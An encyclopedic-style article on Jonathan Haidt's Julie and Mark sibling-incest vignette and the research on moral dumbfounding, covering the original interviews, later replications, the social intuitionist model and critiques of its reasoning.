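# Julie and Mark: Haidt's harmless-incest story and moral dumbfounding

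## The story and the experiments on moral dumbfounding

In psychology, moral dumbfounding means keeping a moral judgment despite having no reasons that support it. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist then at the University of Virginia, introduced the term in 2000 with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy. The standard example is Haidt's story of two adult siblings, Julie and Mark, who have consensual sex without harming anyone. Most people who hear it say the siblings did wrong, and some still say so after admitting they cannot explain why.

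The story mattered because it challenged what most psychologists then believed about moral judgment. Lawrence Kohlberg, the leading figure, gave people dilemmas and studied the arguments they used to resolve them. On his account, and on rationalist models generally, people reach moral judgments mainly by reasoning about things like harm, rights and fairness. Someone who judges this way and finds no such problem with an act should not condemn it. Haidt based his rival account, the social intuitionist model, partly on people who still condemned what Julie and Mark did.

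### The story and its no-harm stipulations

Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (2001) opens with the story and made it famous. Julie and Mark are brother and sister, travelling in France on their summer vacation from college. One night, alone in a cabin by the sea, they decide that having sex would be fun and a new experience. Julie is already on the pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again. They keep the night a secret, which makes them feel closer. Haidt then asks whether what they did was OK.

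Nearly every detail after the mention of the cabin answers an objection. The two forms of contraception address the worry about inbreeding. Both siblings enjoy the night, so it is hard to argue that either was hurt. They keep it secret, which avoids a scandal among family and friends, and they feel closer afterward, so it has not damaged their relationship. They also decide not to do it again, which rules out a long affair that might end in discovery or heartbreak. Haidt told the philosopher Tamler Sommers, in an interview that Sommers published as *Jonathan Haidt* (2005), that participants most often raised genetic abnormalities and damage to the relationship. The contraception and the closer bond therefore answer the most common objections. But these details rule out harm only for readers who believe them, and critics doubt that most readers do.

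According to Haidt, people typically say at once that the act was wrong and then look for a reason. They mention inbreeding, then remember that the siblings used contraception. They suggest that the siblings will suffer emotionally, though the story rules that out too. Many eventually admit that they cannot explain their judgment and say they "just know it's wrong".

Haidt, Björklund and Murphy defined moral dumbfounding as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons". Later authors have used looser versions. McHugh (2018), in the doctoral thesis *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, treats two parts of the definition as essential: the person keeps the judgment and has no reasons for it. Stubbornness and puzzlement are then the expected reactions of someone who notices being in that position. They still help to distinguish a person who cannot give a reason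 from one who will not.

### Earlier studies of harmless offences

Haidt had already come across something similar in a study he published with Koller and Dias in 1993, which compared moral judgments in Brazil and the United States across ages and social classes. Their stories described acts that offend people but hurt nobody: a family eats its dog after a car has killed it, someone cuts up the national flag and cleans the bathroom with it, a brother and sister kiss on the mouth. Haidt later wrote that most participants said nobody was hurt but still usually called the acts wrong. How much participants said it would bother them to see an act predicted their verdicts better than anything they said about harm.

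Some participants in both countries justified their verdicts with sentences such as "Because it's wrong to eat your dog". Such answers are unsupported declarations, which repeat the verdict instead of giving a reason. Researchers later used them as one of the signs by which to recognise dumbfounding. The 1993 team had not set out to study dumbfounding and noted these answers among many others.

In a 2001 study, Haidt and Hersh interviewed American conservatives and liberals about homosexuality, incest and other sexual matters. Participants' feelings again predicted whether they condemned an act, while perceived harm did not. Many participants stuttered, laughed and expressed surprise when they could not find reasons for their views, yet did not change their minds. Conservatives did this more than liberals on some issues. Neither study shows whether the feelings came before the judgments,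 though, since people who think an act wrong for a good reason would also mind watching it.

### The interviews of 2000

To observe moral dumbfounding directly, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy interviewed students one at a time and argued with them. Each student faced five tasks. One was Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, in which a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Two were moral stories without victims. One of these was Julie and Mark, and in the other a woman who works in a pathology lab takes home a piece of a donated human body, cooks it and eats it. The last two tasks had no moral content but were likely to provoke a strong reaction. In one, the interviewer dipped a sterilised cockroach in juice and asked the student to drink the juice. In the other, he offered the student two dollars to sign a paper selling him their soul, with a printed note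 that the contract was not binding.

The researchers used the Heinz dilemma as the control. They predicted that it would be the only task to encourage analytical reasoning, so they compared each of the other four tasks with it, according to *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture slides that quotes the manuscript at length.

Each time, the student gave a verdict, or agreed or refused to do the task, and offered any reasons. The interviewer then played devil's advocate. If a student condemned Julie and Mark, he replied mainly that they had done no harm and that an act is not wrong merely because it is disgusting. Afterwards the student rated how confused, irritated and confident he or she had felt, and how far the judgment had rested on reasoning or on gut feeling. The team filmed the conversations and checked them for signs of dumbfounding. They counted unsupported declarations, arguments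 that the student dropped or that led nowhere, and uses of "I don't know". They also recorded laughter, doubtful faces and fiddling with a pen. They put the most trust in a student's plain admission of having no reason.

Students made the fewest such admissions about Heinz and significantly more about incest, cannibalism and the sale of the soul. Refusing two dollars for a worthless piece of paper is hardly a moral judgment, so the soul result suggests that people can run out of reasons for all sorts of firm refusals, not just moral ones. Haidt told Sommers that some students were flustered, while others were what Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly said that the act was just wrong.

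McHugh points out a flaw in the comparison with Heinz. Most students approved of what Heinz did but condemned the incest and the cannibalism, so the interviewer was arguing against an approval in Heinz's case and a condemnation in the others. People may simply find condemnations harder to defend.

The manuscript doesn't report how many students were dumbfounded, but it includes a table of their verdicts. At the start, 20% of the students said that the siblings' act was OK, and by the end 32% did. Royzman, Kim and Leeman cite this table in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) and subtract the final 32% from 100% to get a "moral dumbfounding estimate of 68%". This figure counts every student who had not come round to "OK" by the end of the interview. It therefore includes any student who still had a reason and stood by it, and any who gave up a reason because the interviewer had dismissed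 it but privately thought it sound, though neither fits the definition of dumbfounding.

The evidence is also thin by ordinary standards. The study came out only as a 29-page report from Lund University's psychology department, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy's *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), and most later authors cite the Virginia manuscript, which lists Haidt first. No journal reviewed it. Haidt explained in a foreword that it merely described an interesting phenomenon. The final sample was 30 people, according to McHugh, whose own repetition of the interviews had 31. The 32% in the table doesn't match any whole number of people out of 30, so a few verdicts on this story were probably missing.

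Haidt and Björklund wrote in 2008 that they had run a second study, not included in the manuscript, in which half the participants had to do an attention task at the same time. The added cognitive load increased dumbfounding but did not change the verdicts. McHugh later ran four experiments with cognitive load for the thesis and found only weak evidence of an effect.

### Repeating the interviews

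For 17 years nobody published a direct replication. Then McHugh, McGann and colleagues reported one set of interviews and three computer surveys in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017). For the interviews, which McHugh's thesis describes in detail, they recruited 31 students and graduates in Limerick, Ireland. They dropped the cockroach and soul tasks and added a trolley dilemma, in which a man pushes a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. They also changed the control story to have the druggist get Heinz arrested, so that participants would find something to condemn there too.

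Under the written definition McHugh and colleagues set in advance, participants were dumbfounded on a story if they admitted to having no reason, or if they made an unsupported declaration and then offered nothing else when the interviewer questioned it. By this standard 18 of the 31 (58%) were dumbfounded about Julie and Mark, 11 about the cannibalism, three about the trolley and none about Heinz. Dumbfounded participants laughed more than twice as often as those who gave reasons, smiled for twice as much of the time and spent longer in silence. A weakness of the study is that McHugh coded all the videos, knowing what it was meant to find. Still, the stories ranked in the same order as in 2000.

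These interviews also make it possible to check how good a stand-in the 68% was. After discussing the trolley story, 22 people still called the push wrong, but only three of them were dumbfounded. On the cannibalism story, 23 kept their verdict and 11 of them were dumbfounded. On the incest story, 20 kept their verdict and 18 of them were dumbfounded, so there the two counts nearly match. Haidt's story does seem to leave people with less to say in an interview than the other stories do. But eight of those 18 never admitted to lacking a reason. They said only that it was just wrong, which some critics interpret as stating a norm.

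### The critical slide

An interview also puts a person under social pressure to give way, so McHugh and colleagues moved the task onto a computer. Participants read a story, rated the act and then read counter-arguments to the usual objections. They then saw what the researchers call the critical slide, where they read that the act had harmed nobody and had to choose one of three answers to the question of how there could be anything wrong with it.

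The first survey gave 72 students three possible answers: there is nothing wrong, the act is just wrong ("Incest is just wrong"), or it is wrong and they can give a valid reason. Many chose "just wrong" on every story, but anyone who believes in a norm against incest might choose an answer worded that way. In the next two surveys, McHugh and colleagues replaced it with "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Across the four stories, the rate of choosing this answer was 20% among college students and 16% among workers on an online platform. The rates rose to 32% and 24% when the researchers also counted people who claimed to have a reason and then typed an unsupported declaration.

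All of these participants came from Western countries. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, gave the same task to students at a university in China, to Indian graduates, and to a mixed group mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. They omitted the incest and cannibalism stories for the third group because they considered them too offensive. The table shows how many people in each sample admitted to having no reason. For the Limerick interviews, it excludes unsupported declarations so that the columns are roughly comparable.

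| Story | Limerick interviews (31 people) | China (42) | India (181) | Mostly Middle East and North Africa (253) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incest | 32.3% | 16.7% | 18.2% | not used |
| Cannibalism | 25.8% | 31.0% | 24.3% | not used |
| Trolley | 9.7% | 21.4% | 26.0% | 19.0% |
| Heinz | 0% | 19.0% | 11.0% | 11.9% |

The figures in the last column are slightly too low, because about a sixth of that group did not answer these questions. Among those who did, the rates were about 23% for the trolley and 14% for Heinz.

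For the incest story, the rates of dumbfounding in the Chinese and Indian samples were close to the 17 to 19% that the same research group had found with this measure in Western samples. Among the Chinese participants, 45% saw nothing wrong with the siblings' act, as did 40% of the Indians. About half the people in each sample were dumbfounded at least once, but each had four chances to be. All the participants were students or graduates, and the Indians read the stories in English, so these results are weak evidence about China or India at large.

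McHugh and colleagues tested each of these rates against zero and found them all significantly higher. This shows very little, because a single person ticking the option is enough to prove that the true rate is not zero. Some people will tick it because they are not paying attention, and others because they have a reason but doubt that it is good enough. Carelessness cannot explain every tick, since more than half of the Indian sample would have had to click at random to produce the 18% rate on the incest story. But the test does not show how much of that 18% would remain without these two groups.

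Heinz is a better comparison, and the surveys give little support to the original contrast. In India, the incest story drew seven percentage points more dumbfounding than Heinz. In China it drew slightly less, with seven people dumbfounded by the incest story and eight by Heinz. The incest and cannibalism stories together did not differ reliably from Heinz and the trolley in either country.

The trolley figures are the strangest. Anyone who condemns pushing a man off a bridge has the obvious reason that it kills him, yet a quarter of the Indian participants ticked that they could not think of a reason. Probably many of them had that one but no longer felt entitled to it after reading several arguments on the other side. McHugh and colleagues accept that this can happen and would still count such people as dumbfounded, since they keep a verdict that they admit they cannot support. They also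 expected to find dumbfounding beyond the taboo stories. In their theory, people learn to classify acts as wrong largely by habit, and may be at a loss to justify any classification whose grounds they have seldom had to discuss. The 19% for Heinz in China is then a finding in its own right. Under the logic of the 2000 design, however, it is the background rate, and subtracting it leaves no dumbfounding in the Chinese data on Julie and Mark.

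## The social intuitionist model and the argument from dumbfounding

Haidt published the social intuitionist model, a general account of moral judgment, in 2001, long before McHugh's surveys. Dumbfounding is only a small part of his case for it. He argues that people usually condemn or approve of an act because of a moral intuition, and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards, when they need to explain themselves to somebody.

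### The rationalist models

Kohlberg thought that people may take their feelings into account when they judge a moral question, but that they decide by reasoning consciously in ordinary moral language. Children first judge acts by what they themselves gain or lose. As they learn to see a situation from other people's points of view, they handle dilemmas in more sophisticated ways.

Elliot Turiel, another leading rationalist, studied how children think about broken rules by asking them whether an act would be OK if there were no rule against it, and whether people could change the rule. Even young children say that some acts, such as hitting, would be wrong whatever the rules were, but they treat other rules as local conventions. In Turiel's view, people think about an act's consequences before deciding whether it is a moral violation. If so, anyone who accepts that Julie and Mark hurt nobody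 should see what they did as at most a breach of convention.

In 1991 Turiel and two colleagues asked young adults about abortion, homosexuality, pornography and incest. Those who condemned an act talked about its harmful consequences, and those who didn't condemn it generally mentioned none. Turiel concluded that people's verdicts depend on what they believe the facts are. People who think life begins at conception, for example, tend to oppose abortion. Haidt objected that the causation could just as well run the other way. Someone with a gut feeling that abortion is bad may come to believe that life begins at conception because that belief supports the feeling.

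### Judgment, intuition and reasoning

Haidt defines a moral judgment as an evaluation of someone's actions or character as good or bad, measured against virtues that a culture or subculture treats as obligatory. He deliberately leaves the boundaries vague. Most philosophers would not call a low-fat diet a moral matter, but people in some health-conscious circles look down on anyone who eats cheeseburgers.

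Haidt defines moral reasoning as conscious, effortful mental activity that goes step by step from information about people to a moral judgment. He defines a moral intuition as a moral judgment that appears suddenly in the mind and carries a sense of good or bad. The person is not aware of having searched for evidence, weighed it or drawn a conclusion.

Haidt says explicitly that intuition and reasoning are both kinds of cognition, so his distinction is not between emotion and reason. An intuition always has a positive or negative charge, but it need not be an emotion such as anger or disgust. Even if the brain produced it by applying an elaborate rule outside awareness, it would still be an intuition in Haidt's sense.

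### The six links

Suppose Anna reads the story of Julie and Mark and later tells it to her friend Ben. Haidt's model has six numbered links, and this example could involve all of them. When Anna reads that the siblings had sex, the judgment that they did wrong comes to her without reasoning (link 1, intuitive judgment). Ben asks her why it was wrong, and she looks for arguments to support the judgment she already has (link 2, post hoc reasoning). She thinks of inbreeding, remembers that the siblings used contraception, and points to the effect on their family instead.

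Anna's argument may change Ben's mind (link 3, reasoned persuasion). Haidt thinks this is rare, and that when it happens, the argument works by triggering a new intuition in Ben rather than through its logic. Ben may have such an intuition if Anna gets him to picture the parents finding out, for example. She may also sway him without any argument, because people tend to take on their friends' judgments (link 4, social persuasion). Ben then answers, and may influence Anna in the same ways. If they start with strong and opposite feelings, Haidt expects the arguments to change little, or even to drive them further apart.

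These four links are the core of the model. In it, a person's reasoning mainly affects other people's moral judgments. The last two links allow people to change their own minds. On the way home, Anna might reflect that the siblings were consenting adults who hurt nobody, and conclude by logic alone that they did nothing wrong (link 5, reasoned judgment). Haidt expects this mainly when the first intuition is weak. Intuitions about incest are usually strong, so Anna would probably say that the night was fine while still feeling that it wasn't. Or she might imagine being Julie, to whom the night seemed happy and harmless (link 6, private reflection). She would then have two competing intuitions, and could go with the stronger one or apply a principle to choose between them.

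Links 5 and 6 of the model allow for people to reason their way to a verdict, so finding someone who did this would not refute it. Haidt and the rationalists disagree about how often it happens. Haidt says it is rare but gives no figure, which makes the model hard to test.

### Four reasons to doubt that reasoning causes judgment

Haidt's first reason is that people constantly evaluate things automatically, and that morality researchers had mostly ignored this. People register words and faces as good or bad within a quarter of a second. Their impression of a stranger after five seconds is almost the same as after watching for much longer.

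His second reason is that people tend to reason like lawyers defending a client. In a 1979 experiment, students with firm opinions about the death penalty read research on both sides. They accepted the evidence that suited them and examined the rest far more critically.

Third, people sincerely make up explanations for what they do. Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter asked participants to take electric shocks, and gave some of them a placebo pill that they were told would produce the same symptoms as a shock. This group took four times as much shock, apparently because they blamed the pill for their racing hearts. Only a quarter of them said they had made this connection. One of the rest suggested he had got used to shocks by building radios as a boy. Haidt thinks people do much the same when asked to justify a moral verdict, and pick from the reasons their culture regards as acceptable.

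Haidt's fourth reason is that moral behaviour varies more with emotion than with reasoning. Psychopaths understand that their actions harm others but don't care. Patients with damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex can still solve hypothetical moral dilemmas, but they feel little and make disastrous decisions in real life. People who score well on tests of moral reasoning do behave somewhat better than others, but Haidt suspects that intelligence and self-control explain much of this.

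Most of this evidence comes from outside the study of moral judgment, so Haidt presents his model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact. He has one experiment that bears directly on moral judgment. He and Thalia Wheatley hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at either the word "take" or the word "often", then asked them to judge six mildly or moderately disgusting stories. Participants condemned the acts more harshly when the story contained their word. Because the stories were already distasteful, the result shows that an unrelated feeling can strengthen a moral judgment, but not that feelings produce the judgment in the first place.

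Haidt insists that the model describes how people make moral judgments, not how they should make them. It therefore does not settle whether Julie and Mark did wrong. He cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who found that following moral intuitions often leads to bad and even disastrous results in public policy.

### The argument from dumbfounding

Dumbfounding comes into the case as something that rationalist models seem unable to explain. Haidt never sets out the argument in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

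1. People keep the verdict that Julie and Mark did wrong.
2. By the end of the conversation, they have no reasons that support it.
3. If the verdict had rested on reasons, they would have dropped it once those reasons failed.
4. So the verdict did not rest on reasons. It came from intuition.

Critics attribute much the same inference to Haidt. According to *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, he argued that if people cannot give valid reasons for condemning the siblings, perhaps their condemnation never came from reasoning.

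The first premise is true of most participants, though some changed their minds in the original interviews. Critics have attacked the second premise most. But even if both are true, the third is doubtful.

People hold on to many kinds of conclusions after losing the argument for them, as Haidt's own evidence on motivated reasoning shows. The students with firm views on the death penalty may have reached them by careful thought or by gut feeling, but they defended them either way. If people defend whatever they already believe, their stubbornness reveals little about how they came to believe it. People also forget their reasons. Someone who worked through a mathematical proof years ago may be unable to reproduce it and still be right to trust the theorem. And a student who loses an argument to a well-prepared interviewer could sensibly conclude that they are bad at arguing, rather than that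 incest is acceptable.

The premise is more plausible when applied to a reason someone has only just thought of. If a student condemns the siblings solely because of the risk of birth defects, a reminder about the contraception ought to make the student waver. So the interviews do support the narrower conclusion that the reasons people gave during the conversation were often not what kept their verdict in place, though the interviews don't show what did. That conclusion is a problem for Kohlberg, who inferred how people judge from the arguments they gave him.

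### What might lie behind the intuition

The psychologist Marc Hauser and the philosopher Susan Dwyer suggest that people apply moral principles they cannot report, much as they apply the rules of grammar. English speakers hear at once that "the child seems sleeping" is wrong, though few can say which rule it breaks.

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested this idea with dilemmas about harm. They first established that people's verdicts followed three principles, then checked whether people mentioned those principles when justifying their verdicts. Participants judged harm worse when someone caused it by acting rather than by failing to act, when it involved physical contact, and when it was a means to an end rather than a side effect. They could generally cite the first two principles but not the one about means and side effects.

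So people can judge by a principle they cannot state. But these principles all concern harm to a victim, and none would condemn Julie and Mark. The obvious rule in their case is that siblings should not have sex, which anyone can put into words. To explain why people cannot justify their judgment, Hauser and Dwyer would need a further principle behind that rule.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, attribute the same silence to how people learn. They argue that people become skilled at sorting acts into right and wrong through repetition, just as a frequent traveller gets better at deciding what belongs in a suitcase. When people disagree about an act, they hear and rehearse reasons as well as verdicts. This seldom happens with incest, because when somebody mentions it, everyone agrees that it is wrong, perhaps with a look of disgust, and the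 subject changes. McHugh and colleagues point out that a Scottish petitions committee dismissed a call to legalise incest without any discussion. People can also struggle to give reasons outside morality, for instance when they have to explain why an imaginary creature is or isn't a cat.

Haidt would accept much of this. He too thinks that children absorb morality mainly by taking part in customs. Children in Orissa, India, learn which parts of a house or temple must stay pure, so religious ideas about purity later seem self-evident to them. But he also holds that evolution prepared the mind for certain moral intuitions, whereas McHugh and colleagues rely on the ordinary learning that produces any other category. Their account implies that people should be less dumbfounded about matters they have often discussed, but their surveys in China and India provided only weak support for this.

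David Pizarro and Paul Bloom raised a different objection in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions* (2003). They argued that reasoning may have shaped the intuition long before the interview. For example, someone who turned against meat because of arguments about animal suffering may later recoil from a steak without going over those arguments again. People can also influence their future reactions by choosing what to pay attention to and which situations to enter.

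Haidt replied in *The Emotional Dog Does Learn New Tricks* (2003). He agreed that private reasoning can do this and noted that his model has two links for it, but he denied that it happens often in everyday life. He is probably right about incest, since few people can have reasoned their way to the view that siblings should not have sex. The objection is stronger for moral views that people adopt against their upbringing.

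On each of these accounts, the verdict comes to mind quickly and without conscious steps, so it counts as an intuition by Haidt's definition. The argument from dumbfounding cannot distinguish between the accounts. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that the verdict is merely a feeling or that reasoning never contributed to it.

### Arguments with and without time to think

Reasoning can change some moral judgments on the spot. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) cites an experiment in which people revised their verdicts when asked to reason consciously. Incest is a harder case, which Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested directly in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*.

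Their participants read about Julie and Mark and then read either a strong or a weak argument in the siblings' defence. The strong argument was that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because inbreeding causes birth defects, and the siblings' contraception removed that danger. The weak one was roughly that making love adds to the love in the world. Some participants rated the act immediately, and others had to wait two minutes first. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among participants who had the two minutes to think.

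This seemed to show people weighing an argument on its merits, even about a taboo. The finding was consistent with Haidt's model, which allows for reasoned persuasion and private reflection, but it suggested that he had underestimated both.

The result has not held up. Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, 2022) ran two preregistered replications with students in the Czech Republic. In the first replication, with 347 students, neither the quality of the argument nor the extra time had any detectable effect. In the second, with 717, the strong argument did very slightly better than the weak one, but the extra time did not increase its advantage.

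The team also wrote a detailed report on the first replication in Czech, *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*. The students rated the siblings' behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), and the four groups gave these average ratings:

| | Weak argument | Strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Rated immediately | 2.37 | 2.52 |
| Rated after two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 |

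The strong argument was ahead by 0.15 points without the wait and by 0.14 with it. The original study had only 142 participants and found a small effect. Herec and colleagues chose a sample large enough to give them a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters as large.

They suggest that their students were harder to persuade because they were less liberal than the original participants, who came from a Harvard study pool. The students did condemn the siblings severely, with 65% choosing one of the two lowest ratings. This left the weak argument little room to lower the ratings further, but the strong argument had plenty of room to raise them and barely did so.

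Two minutes with a single argument is a weak test of what reflection can do over a lifetime. *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (2014) reports that people who do better on tests of reflective thinking condemn acts like this less strongly, and that differences in politics, age and education do not fully explain the link. If people reasoned only to defend their verdicts, good reasoners should reach the same verdicts as everyone else and just argue for them better. However, this correlation cannot show that reflection changed anyone's mind.

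### Judging under cognitive load

Another way to study the mechanism is to make thinking harder. McHugh and colleagues reasoned that finding a reason for a verdict takes effort. They predicted that if people had to remember something at the same time, fewer would be able to give reasons, and more would either admit to having none or decide the act was not wrong.

They first tried this in four small experiments, which McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2018) describe in *Manipulating Moral Dumbfounding*. In the first, 33 people memorised a string of eight letters and digits before reading about Julie and Mark, and another 33 did not. On the critical slide, 12 people in the memory group said they could give a reason, against 21 in the other group. The memory group was no more dumbfounded (six people against seven), but more of its members decided that there was nothing wrong (15 against five).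 In the third, which used dot patterns and took place online, dumbfounding did rise, from 8% to 25%. Load had no reliable effect in the other two experiments.

When McHugh and colleagues pooled the four experiments, 48% of people under cognitive load said they had a reason, compared with 65% of the rest. Two problems weaken this comparison. Everyone in the second experiment had a memory task, so for the pooled figures the researchers compared people who had made an effort at the task with people who hadn't, and these groups may have differed in other ways. In the third and fourth experiments, they excluded 63 people for doing badly on the memory task, which only the load groups had to do.

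A preregistered study of 1,686 people, *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), provided better evidence. McHugh and colleagues found that cognitive load made people less likely to give reasons and more likely to be dumbfounded, but did not lead them to change their judgments.

Haidt's model fits this well, since people reach the same verdict even when they are too busy to defend it. But a learned category, a hidden principle or a conclusion that someone reasoned out years ago could also come to mind without effort. Load may also have little effect on moral verdicts in general. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined experiments on 14,003 people who judged dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. The experiments used distraction, mental fatigue, time pressure and similar methods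 to change how much people deliberated, and Rehren found no significant overall effect on their verdicts. An unchanged verdict on incest is therefore weak evidence that people reached it without reasoning.

The 2023 result is also a problem for the argument from dumbfounding. If cognitive load increases dumbfounding, then some of the people who said they had no reason would have come up with one without the load. Haidt could reply that they would only have made up that reason after reaching their judgment.

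## Whether people have reasons they do not state

Critics who deny the second premise of the argument from dumbfounding think many participants still had reasons to condemn Julie and Mark when the conversation ended. They think the interviewer had failed to answer those reasons or had made it awkward to mention them.

### Four reasons to condemn the siblings

Some people might condemn Julie and Mark because they believe the sex will hurt the siblings or their family, despite what the story says. Others might accept that everything turned out well but object that the siblings took a serious risk. Some may think that sex between siblings breaks a moral norm even if it hurts nobody. Others may be judging the siblings' character, because they think only irresponsible people would do such a thing.

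The interviewer's main reply in the 2000 study, that no harm was done, only addresses actual harm. A drunk driver who gets home safely has done no harm either, but most people would still say the driver acted wrongly. Julie and Mark could not know beforehand that the night would bring them closer. A student who condemns them for risking their relationship can accept every detail of the story and still condemn them.

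The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argued this point in *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Stupefaction* (2012). He called the siblings' behaviour "reckless and licentious", criticising both the risk they took and their character. He also thought the contraception was a distraction, since the real danger was to their relationship as brother and sister. He made a similar argument about the cannibalism story, saying that fewer people would donate their bodies if what the woman had done became known.

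The interviewer also told students that an act is not wrong merely because it is disgusting. Royzman and colleagues point out that Haidt's later questionnaire on moral values includes the statement that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed, and anyone who agrees scores higher on purity. So the interviewer was dismissing a reason that Haidt would later recognise as a moral one. Purity and harm are also central to Guglielmo's critique, *Unfounded dumbfounding* (2018).

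In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) tested whether risk affects people's verdicts. They made Julie and Mark first cousins so that fewer people would give the harshest rating. In their first experiment, people who thought it more likely that the night could have caused harm condemned it more strongly (a correlation of 0.64). In their last experiment, some participants read about three things that could have gone wrong: the contraception failing, the relationship suffering and the family finding out. Others read about three neutral changes, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. The first group's average wrongness rating was 5.04 out of 7, compared with 4.57 for the second.

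Thinking about risk therefore makes people somewhat harsher, but most of the condemnation was there without the reminder. In another of these experiments, disgust was more closely associated with the verdicts than risk was (0.80 against 0.61). The same was true for a story about adult siblings who kiss passionately.

### Whether readers believe the story

Royzman and colleagues suspected that many people simply don't believe the no-harm stipulations. In their first study, 24 students read the story and rated how believable four claims were, from 0 to 100. These were the average ratings:

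| Claim | Average rating |
|---|---|
| They will keep it a secret | 83 |
| They will not do it again | 37 |
| It will not harm their relationship | 24.75 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 |

Every student gave at least one of the claims a rating of 40 or less. This is unsurprising, because people find it hard to set aside what they know about the world when they read fiction, and to discard beliefs even when told to. In a 1980 experiment, Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave people evidence that risk-takers make better or worse firefighters, then thoroughly discredited it. The participants still judged much as if the link were real.

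The last claim in the table is hard to believe about almost any love affair, though, and Royzman and colleagues had no comparison story, so they could not show how much of the doubt was about incest. Haidt's story also describes how the siblings felt afterwards but not the years that followed, so a reader can believe all of it and still expect trouble later.

### How an interviewer can produce dumbfounding

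Haidt could reply that the interviewer's arguments were meant to remove such doubts. Royzman and colleagues therefore interviewed 28 students in a second study. Each gave a verdict and picked reasons from a list: the act will harm the siblings, it will harm those close to them, it could have harmed either, or it carries the dangers of inbreeding. Students could also add their own reasons, or say that they had no strong reason at this point but just felt it was wrong. The interviewer then went over the no-harm stipulations, called it "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur", and asked for a verdict and reasons again.

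Twenty-one of the students condemned the act, and none of the 19 who then heard this speech changed their minds. The average number of reasons they listed fell from about two to 0.28. Fifteen students chose the "no strong reason" option, two of them before the speech. By the standards of the 2000 interviews, they looked dumbfounded. But in the credulity check that followed, none of the 21 believed there would be no bad consequences, and only two believed the relationship would not suffer.

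The interviewer had told the students to bear in mind that nobody had been or would be harmed. A student who then said "it will ruin their relationship" would be contradicting the interviewer. A cooperative student would probably treat the absence of harm as a rule of the exercise and look for another kind of answer. Some students even withdrew reasons that the interviewer had not addressed. Ten had said that incest breaks a norm or is inherently immoral, and seven of them ended up choosing "no strong reason".

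When Royzman and colleagues asked 17 students about the contradiction, all agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons about harm. Most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm occurred, though about a third could not explain it. Royzman and colleagues compare an admission of dumbfounding obtained this way to a false confession.

This is good evidence that people can say they have no reason when they do have one. It is weaker evidence about what happened in 2000, because the original interviewers may not have insisted as firmly that no harm *would* occur. Having no strong reason is also different from having no reason at all. And students who agree with a researcher that they were inconsistent may be giving in to pressure again.

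The credulity check also has a problem. Five of the seven students who didn't condemn the siblings also doubted that there would be no bad consequences, so this doubt does not always lead to condemnation. The question about the siblings' relationship separated the groups much better. Only one of the seven expected the relationship to suffer, compared with 19 of the 21 who condemned the act.

### Counting the people without reasons

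In their third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for students who had no reason at all. They asked 53 students for a verdict on the story. Four weeks later, the students chose between two statements about breaking an established moral norm just for fun: that it is wrong only if someone is harmed, or that it is inherently wrong. They then took the credulity check. To count as having no reason, a student had to choose the first statement and believe both that the relationship would not suffer and that there would be no bad consequences.

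Only 14 students qualified, and four of them had condemned the siblings. The researchers interviewed these four and pointed out the inconsistency where necessary. One withdrew the condemnation, another decided that breaking a norm can be wrong without harm after all, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth still condemned the act and could not or would not resolve the inconsistency, which gave a dumbfounding rate of 1 in 53, or 1.9%.

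The study cannot show that dumbfounding is as rare as this figure suggests. The 39 students who failed to qualify could not count as dumbfounded whatever they said, and four of the 14 who qualified condemned the act before the interviews. McHugh and colleagues object that the interviews pressured those four to be consistent. If so, social pressure removed dumbfounding in this study, whereas Royzman and colleagues argue that it produced dumbfounding in the original one. Butterfill, in *Lecture 03 handout*, is also unconvinced, because Haidt's method was to compare harmless cases with others and Royzman and colleagues used only the incest story.

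It is more informative to compare students with and without reasons. About 32 of the 39 who had a reason by this measure condemned the siblings, compared with four of the 14 who had none. Most of the students who saw no harm and accepted that harmless acts are fine approved, as a rationalist would expect.

The study also gives some support to a more generous reading of unsupported declarations. The twenty students who had justified their verdict with answers like "Incest is fundamentally wrong" were more likely to say, four weeks later, that breaking a norm is inherently wrong. When Royzman and colleagues asked people who held this view to explain it, 71% mentioned bad consequences for people in general. That may be why participants talk about inbreeding even though Julie and Mark used contraception. They could be defending the rule against incest, which they assume applies to everyone.

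### Whether perceived harm comes before the verdict

Haidt thought people condemned Julie and Mark because of a flash of revulsion. In 2009, Royzman, Leeman and Baron found that easily disgusted people were no more likely than others to condemn the pair, but people who saw harm in the act were more likely to. Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011) note that the 2009 study found the same for spitting at a dinner table. In the 2015 study, nausea and similar reactions to the story predicted condemnation, but not reliably once the researchers accounted for whether students expected the relationship to suffer.

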